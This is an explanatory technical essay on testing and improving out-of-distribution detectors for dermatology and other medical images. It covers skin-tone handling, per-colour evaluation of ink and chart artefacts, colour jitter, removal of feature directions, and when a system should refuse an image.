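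However, a model may need the skin tone to interpret the lesion. A brown patch with an L* of 45 stands out clearly on skin with an L* of 65 but has no lightness contrast with skin that also has an L* of 45. The same pixel values can therefore mean different things on different people, and a network that has unlearned skin tone may be unable to distinguish these cases.

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that modern models can learn what a disease looks like in each group, but that training often favours the majority. On this view, the remedy is to correct that bias without withholding group information from the model. A disease may still be harder to recognise in one group than in another, and rebalancing would not then make the results equal.

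The case for letting a model use skin tone as context seems stronger than the case for making it unlearn skin tone, provided that developers measure missed cancers and false alarms separately for each skin-tone group. Unlearning makes more sense when skin tone correlates with the diagnosis only because of where the images came from, for example when one clinic supplied most of the dark-skinned patients and most of the benign lesions. Even then, developers need reliable skin-tone labels to check that the model has not become worse at recognising disease on darker skin.

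## Testing and correcting an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector can have a good average score and still let most images with one colour of ink pass, because the average depends on which colours are common in the test images. A test should therefore treat each colour separately:

1. List the artefacts and colours that the clinic is likely to produce.
2. Collect real examples, and make copies in which only the artefact's colour changes.
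3. Choose the detector, its settings and its threshold without using the final test images.
4. Measure how many images of each colour pass, and report every colour and the worst one with confidence intervals.
5. Measure how accurate the diagnoses are on the images that pass.

### Preparing the images

The list of colours should come from the clinic, because public collections contain very few examples of some inks. ISIC has only 22 photographs with green ink alone. Staff can name the markers, charts and dressings they use, and an assessor can photograph each ink on skin with the clinic's own camera. Anthony and colleagues have published colour labels for 11,355 images, which can supply more examples.

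The assessor can make the colour-swapped copies with an existing method that shifts all of an artefact's pixels by the same amount. The original study gave each chart one new colour, but a clinic's test can include a copy in every colour on the list. Each colour then appears beside the same lesions, at the same size and in the same position, so only the colour or the editing can cause a difference in detection.

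To check whether the editing itself affects the scores, the assessor can also change the colour of some artefacts very slightly, which should hardly change their scores. A large colour shift can push pixel values below 0 or above 255. The software cuts these values off at the limits, which flattens the texture. The assessor should leave out copies in which this happens to many pixels.

### Choosing the settings and the threshold

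Anthony and colleagues tested the KNN detector, which scores an image by its distance to nearby training images, using ResNet18 and 330 combinations of layer and number of neighbours. They picked the best combination using the test artefacts, which a clinic cannot do.

Gutbrod and colleagues divide their unfamiliar images into a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final result. This is stricter than using the same images for both, but the two sets still contain the same kinds of unfamiliar image. A developer can make the test harder by choosing the settings on images with charts and testing on images with ink. All photographs of one patient should stay in the same set.

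Setting the threshold requires only ordinary images. Suppose ten ordinary images have KNN distances of 1 to 10. A threshold of 8 passes eight of them and flags two. The detector would then pass an image with ink at a distance of 7 and flag one at a distance of 9.

### How many images with ink pass

Anthony and colleagues report a measure called FPR@TPR80 for 30 detectors. Their supplement does not define it, but it appears to be the share of images with an artefact that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 80% of ordinary images. Most of the values for red ink are exact multiples of 1/550, as expected if 25 classifiers each processed 22 photographs with red ink. There would be no reason for this pattern if the measure were the share of ordinary images that the detector flags.

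The table gives this share for six detectors with ResNet18. FeatureNorm scores an image by the overall size of its features, and NAN is a variant that also accounts for inactive features. "Similar" charts are red, orange or yellow, like the lesions.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 24% | 57% | 10% | 11% |
| Mahalanobis | 54% | 64% | 1% | 1% |
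| FeatureNorm | 35% | 78% | 60% | 65% |
| NAN | 32% | 85% | 46% | 54% |
| NuSA | 48% | 48% | 83% | 84% |
| MCP | 52% | 52% | 73% | 75% |

KNN would let through about 24% of images with red ink, compared with 57% of those with purple, black or green ink. Flagging a fifth of all images at random would let 80% through, and NAN did worse than that on the purple, black and green inks. NuSA did best on these inks but still let 48% through. A stricter threshold would catch more inked images, but it would also refuse more ordinary photographs, and the clinic would already be refusing one in five.

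The 24% figure for red ink is uncertain because it represents only about five of 22 photographs. The 95% confidence interval for five of 22 runs from about 10% to 43%, compared with about 55% to 59% for the 2,342 photographs with other inks. With about 100 independent photographs per colour, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. If some patients have several photographs, the assessor should calculate the interval by resampling patients instead of images.

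As with the small skin-tone groups, the colour with the worst result may have scored low partly by chance. Testing the detector on a second set of photographs in that colour would show whether the weakness is real.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which the supplement also reports, is unsuitable for comparing colours. The published values suggest that it depends on the number of images in each group, although the supplement describes it as unaffected. KNN has an AURC of 0.06% for red ink and 14.76% for the other inks (lower is better), a far larger difference than in any of its other scores. Artefacts make up 0.35% of the images in the red-ink test and 27% in the test of other inks, which alone could produce most of the difference.

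### Does refusing an image prevent an error?

A detector can find many unfamiliar images without preventing many wrong diagnoses. If 25 of 1,000 photographs contained purple, black or green ink, KNN at the 80% threshold would flag about 11 of those 25, along with 195 of the 975 ordinary photographs.

Anthony and colleagues report accuracies of 90.8% on ordinary images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones. At those rates, the 206 flagged photographs would include about 21 wrong diagnoses, 18 of them on ordinary photographs. Flagging 206 photographs at random would catch about 20. This comparison assumes that the ordinary photographs KNN flags are no harder to diagnose than the rest, which the assessor should check. If the assumption holds, a doctor would review a fifth of all patients' photographs for almost no benefit over choosing photographs at random.

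A study of fetal ultrasound shows most clearly why accuracy should be measured on the images that pass the detector. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise four standard views of the fetus, and trained others on the same images to recognise the scanner, the type of ultrasound image, or the mother's weight group. They combined each of the four tasks with each of eight ways of measuring a network's uncertainty and trained every combination five times, for a total of 160 networks.

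The networks trained to recognise scanners were best at detecting images from another hospital and images taken with less advanced scanners in Africa. The networks trained on the fetal views were much better at detecting unfamiliar anatomy from the original collection. On unfamiliar anatomy from the other hospital, the scanner networks were slightly better, perhaps because some of those images came from different ultrasound probes.

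Wong and colleagues then used each uncertainty score to decide when to reject the fetal-view classifier's predictions. They measured the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images at many thresholds. The scanner networks now generally did worse than the networks trained on the views themselves, even for images from the other hospital and from Africa.

A toy example shows how this can happen. A classifier makes 5 errors on 50 images from a familiar scanner and 10 on 50 images from a new one. A perfect scanner detector rejects all 50 new images, and the classifier is right on 45 of the remaining 50, or 90%. A second detector, using a different score, rejects a mix of 50 images from the two scanners that includes 12 of the 15 errors. The classifier is then right on 47 of the remaining 50, or 94%, even though the second detector is worse at recognising the new scanner.

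Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that suits the detector's purpose. If the detector is meant to warn a hospital that its equipment has changed, developers should measure how well it finds unfamiliar images. Accuracy on the remaining images matters more if the detector is used to decide which patients need a doctor's opinion.

### Training with varied colours

If the test reveals a weak colour, colour jitter is the easiest correction to try. Anthony and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. The light version multiplied each by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the heavy version by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. Neither version changed the hue, so red marks did not become blue.

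The table gives AUROCs from the published supplement, first for red ink and then for the other inks. CoP scores an image by how poorly a few principal components describe its features. ASH removes or simplifies part of the last hidden layer before calculating the classifier's confidence.

| Detector | No jitter | Light jitter | Heavy jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.857 / 0.701 | 0.901 / 0.773 | 0.879 / 0.792 |
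| Mahalanobis | 0.770 / 0.636 | 0.856 / 0.709 | 0.873 / 0.752 |
| CoP | 0.717 / 0.658 | 0.770 / 0.703 | 0.796 / 0.698 |
| MCP | 0.698 / 0.687 | 0.635 / 0.718 | 0.584 / 0.717 |
| ASH | 0.724 / 0.730 | 0.533 / 0.435 | 0.572 / 0.428 |

Light jitter improved detection of the other inks for 13 of the 17 feature-based detectors, and heavy jitter improved it for 15. Detection can improve even when the gap between colours grows. Jitter improved CoP on both red ink and the other inks, but widened its gap because red ink gained more. For all 13 confidence-based detectors, however, both light and heavy jitter made red ink harder to find. MCP had detected all the inks almost equally well, but after heavy jitter its score for red ink was 13 points lower than for the others.

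Results with the transformer network were more extreme. Light jitter raised the scores of Residual, a feature-based detector, from 0.807 and 0.739 to 0.968 and 0.865. For ViM, which combines features with the classifier's output, the score for red ink fell from 0.707 to 0.398, well below chance.

Light jitter lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 0.1 percentage points, but heavy jitter lowered it by 5.5. The larger drop would mean about 54 more wrong diagnoses among the 975 ordinary photographs in the earlier example. The classifier would misdiagnose only about six of the 25 photographs with ink, so even a perfect ink detector could not prevent as many errors as heavy jitter would add. Light jitter is therefore worth testing with a feature-based detector, while heavy jitter is hard to justify.

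### Removing the directions that respond to colour

The other correction changes the detector's features and leaves the classifier alone. As the section on unseen artefacts explained, colour differences between inks tend to lie along directions in which the training images also vary greatly. Anthony and colleagues select the five principal components that best separate artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours, and remove them:

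*F*<sub>⊥</sub> = (*I* − *UU*<sup>T</sup>) *F*

Here *F* is the image's list of features, the columns of *U* are the five directions, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying *F* by *UU*<sup>T</sup> gives the part of the features that lies along the five directions, and the formula subtracts that part. The detector then uses the result, *F*<sub>⊥</sub>, for both the training images and the new image.

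Removing information can improve a detector if ordinary images vary too much in the removed directions. The features in the following toy example have one colour direction with a variance of 25 and one other direction with a variance of 1. The scores are Mahalanobis distances.

| Image | Shift in colour | Other shift | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark mole, no ink | 15 | 1 | 15²/25 + 1²/1 = 10 | 1 |
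| Typical mole with black ink | 5 | 2.5 | 5²/25 + 2.5²/1 = 7.25 | 6.25 |

Before the correction, the dark mole seems more unusual than the ink. Removing the colour direction reverses their order.

To test the method, Anthony and colleagues used charts to find the five directions, then applied the correction to images with ink. The table gives AUROCs from their published supplement. XOOD-M is a detector based on extreme feature values.

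| Detector | Red ink, before | Other ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| FeatureNorm | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.753 | 0.745 |
| NAN | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.610 |

For the first three detectors, the correction nearly closed the gap without making red ink harder to find. It added only about 2 milliseconds per image. For XOOD-M, the correction also narrowed the gap but made detection worse for every ink. On charts, the scores fell from 0.885 and 0.848 to 0.612 and 0.598.

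The improvement on ink suggests that the selected directions respond to colour in general, not just to charts. However, both artefacts came from ISIC and their colours overlapped, so the result does not show that the correction would work for a new camera or an unrelated colour.

The detector's performance depends heavily on how many directions are removed. With the Mahalanobis detector, removing two raised the AUROC for the other inks from 0.636 to 0.670, and removing five raised it to 0.758. Removing ten lowered it to 0.594, and removing 20 lowered it to 0.470. Anthony and colleagues explain that removing this many also removes structure needed for the task. The scores for five directions match their final ink results, so they seem to have compared these options on the test images. A developer should choose the number on separate images, especially as removing too many directions can make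 the detector worse than removing none.

The method also needs example artefacts in known colours, both similar and dissimilar to the lesion. A clinic without enough examples could use colour-swapped copies. The published results cover only ink and charts. Before relying on the correction, a clinic should test the detector on unfamiliar diseases, because a disease that differs from familiar ones mainly in colour could become harder to detect.

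### Combining detectors

A developer may want to combine a feature-based detector with a confidence-based one, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with the Mahalanobis detector and MCP. They did not compare the pair with single detectors that rejected the same number of images, so some of the improvement in accuracy may come from rejecting more images.

If two detectors each keep 80% of ordinary images and reject images independently, together they keep 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. To keep 80% together, each must keep about 89%, which lets more artefacts pass each detector. A fair comparison would use thresholds at which the pair rejects the same share of ordinary images as each detector does alone.

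A detector that combines features and confidence in a single score, as ViM does, can still do poorly on some artefacts. At the 80% threshold, ViM missed about half of the images with ink, whatever the colour, and 62% to 65% of those with charts. The Mahalanobis detector missed only about 1% of the chart images. Combining the Mahalanobis detector with NuSA, which did best on dissimilar inks, would be worth testing.

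*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) describes a newer detector that makes heatmaps at several depths of the network and combines them, weighting each by the network's confidence. The paper reports that masking some of the features further improves the separation of familiar and unfamiliar images. Developers should still test such a detector on each colour separately, because good overall separation can hide poor separation for a particular colour.

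### What OpenMIBOOD tests about colour

OpenMIBOOD, the benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, includes many colour differences but seldom isolates them. Its tissue slides come closest, because two groups differ from the training data mainly in the scanner and so show how a detector responds to a new device. The other groups also differ in cancer type or species, and most in appearance too, so a high score does not show which difference the detector responded to.

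The far-OOD images in this benchmark show cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains, so a detector might recognise them by colour without responding to the cells' shape. Testing a detector that uses only the average red, green and blue values would show how well these images can be detected by colour alone.

Gutbrod and colleagues separated surgical video frames without smoke from those with medium and heavy smoke, which tests a gradual change in appearance while the instruments remain familiar. They also cropped the strong black borders from one set of unfamiliar videos, because the borders would have been an easy cue. But none of the OpenMIBOOD benchmarks includes the same artefact in several colours, so a good result does not show whether a detector will miss black ink.

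### Should a model cope with an artefact or refuse the image?

The effect of refusals on patients is one argument for making the classifier robust to harmless artefacts and other changes in appearance, and using the detector only for new diseases. Doctors often mark lesions they are worried about, so a system that refuses inked photographs may be unavailable when it is most needed. Clinics with older equipment could also receive more refusals because their images look unfamiliar. Yet a review that Gutbrod and colleagues cite notes that a classifier may remain accurate on some unfamiliar images, such as low-contrast X-rays.

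Anthony and colleagues favour refusal, arguing that an artefact can hide or distort the evidence needed for a diagnosis. If ink covers the border of a mole, for instance, more training cannot recover what lies underneath. The classifier may still answer confidently, and even a correct answer may be a coincidence. Privacy rules and practical limits also prevent developers from collecting examples of every possible artefact for training. Gutbrod and colleagues add that detection and robustness should be measured separately, because a combined score gives less precise information about either.

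Whether to refuse images with an artefact depends largely on whether they still contain enough evidence for a diagnosis, which an assessor can test for each artefact. If the classifier is as accurate on lesions with ink as on the same lesions without it, refusing the inked images only creates work. If it is less accurate with ink, refusing them is reasonable until the developer has corrected the classifier and repeated the test.

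A detector trained on images with ink may not flag an image even when ink covers most of the lesion. For known artefacts such as ink, a separate program that outlines the ink and measures how much of the lesion it covers would be more dependable. It could also prompt staff to clean the skin and take another photograph, which is less work than a specialist's review if the patient is still in the room.

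Regulation is another reason to document these choices. Anthony and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI-based medical software, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as highlighting the need to handle unfamiliar inputs. They do not quote specific requirements, and the EU later adopted the Act in an amended form, so developers should check the current texts for their legal duties.
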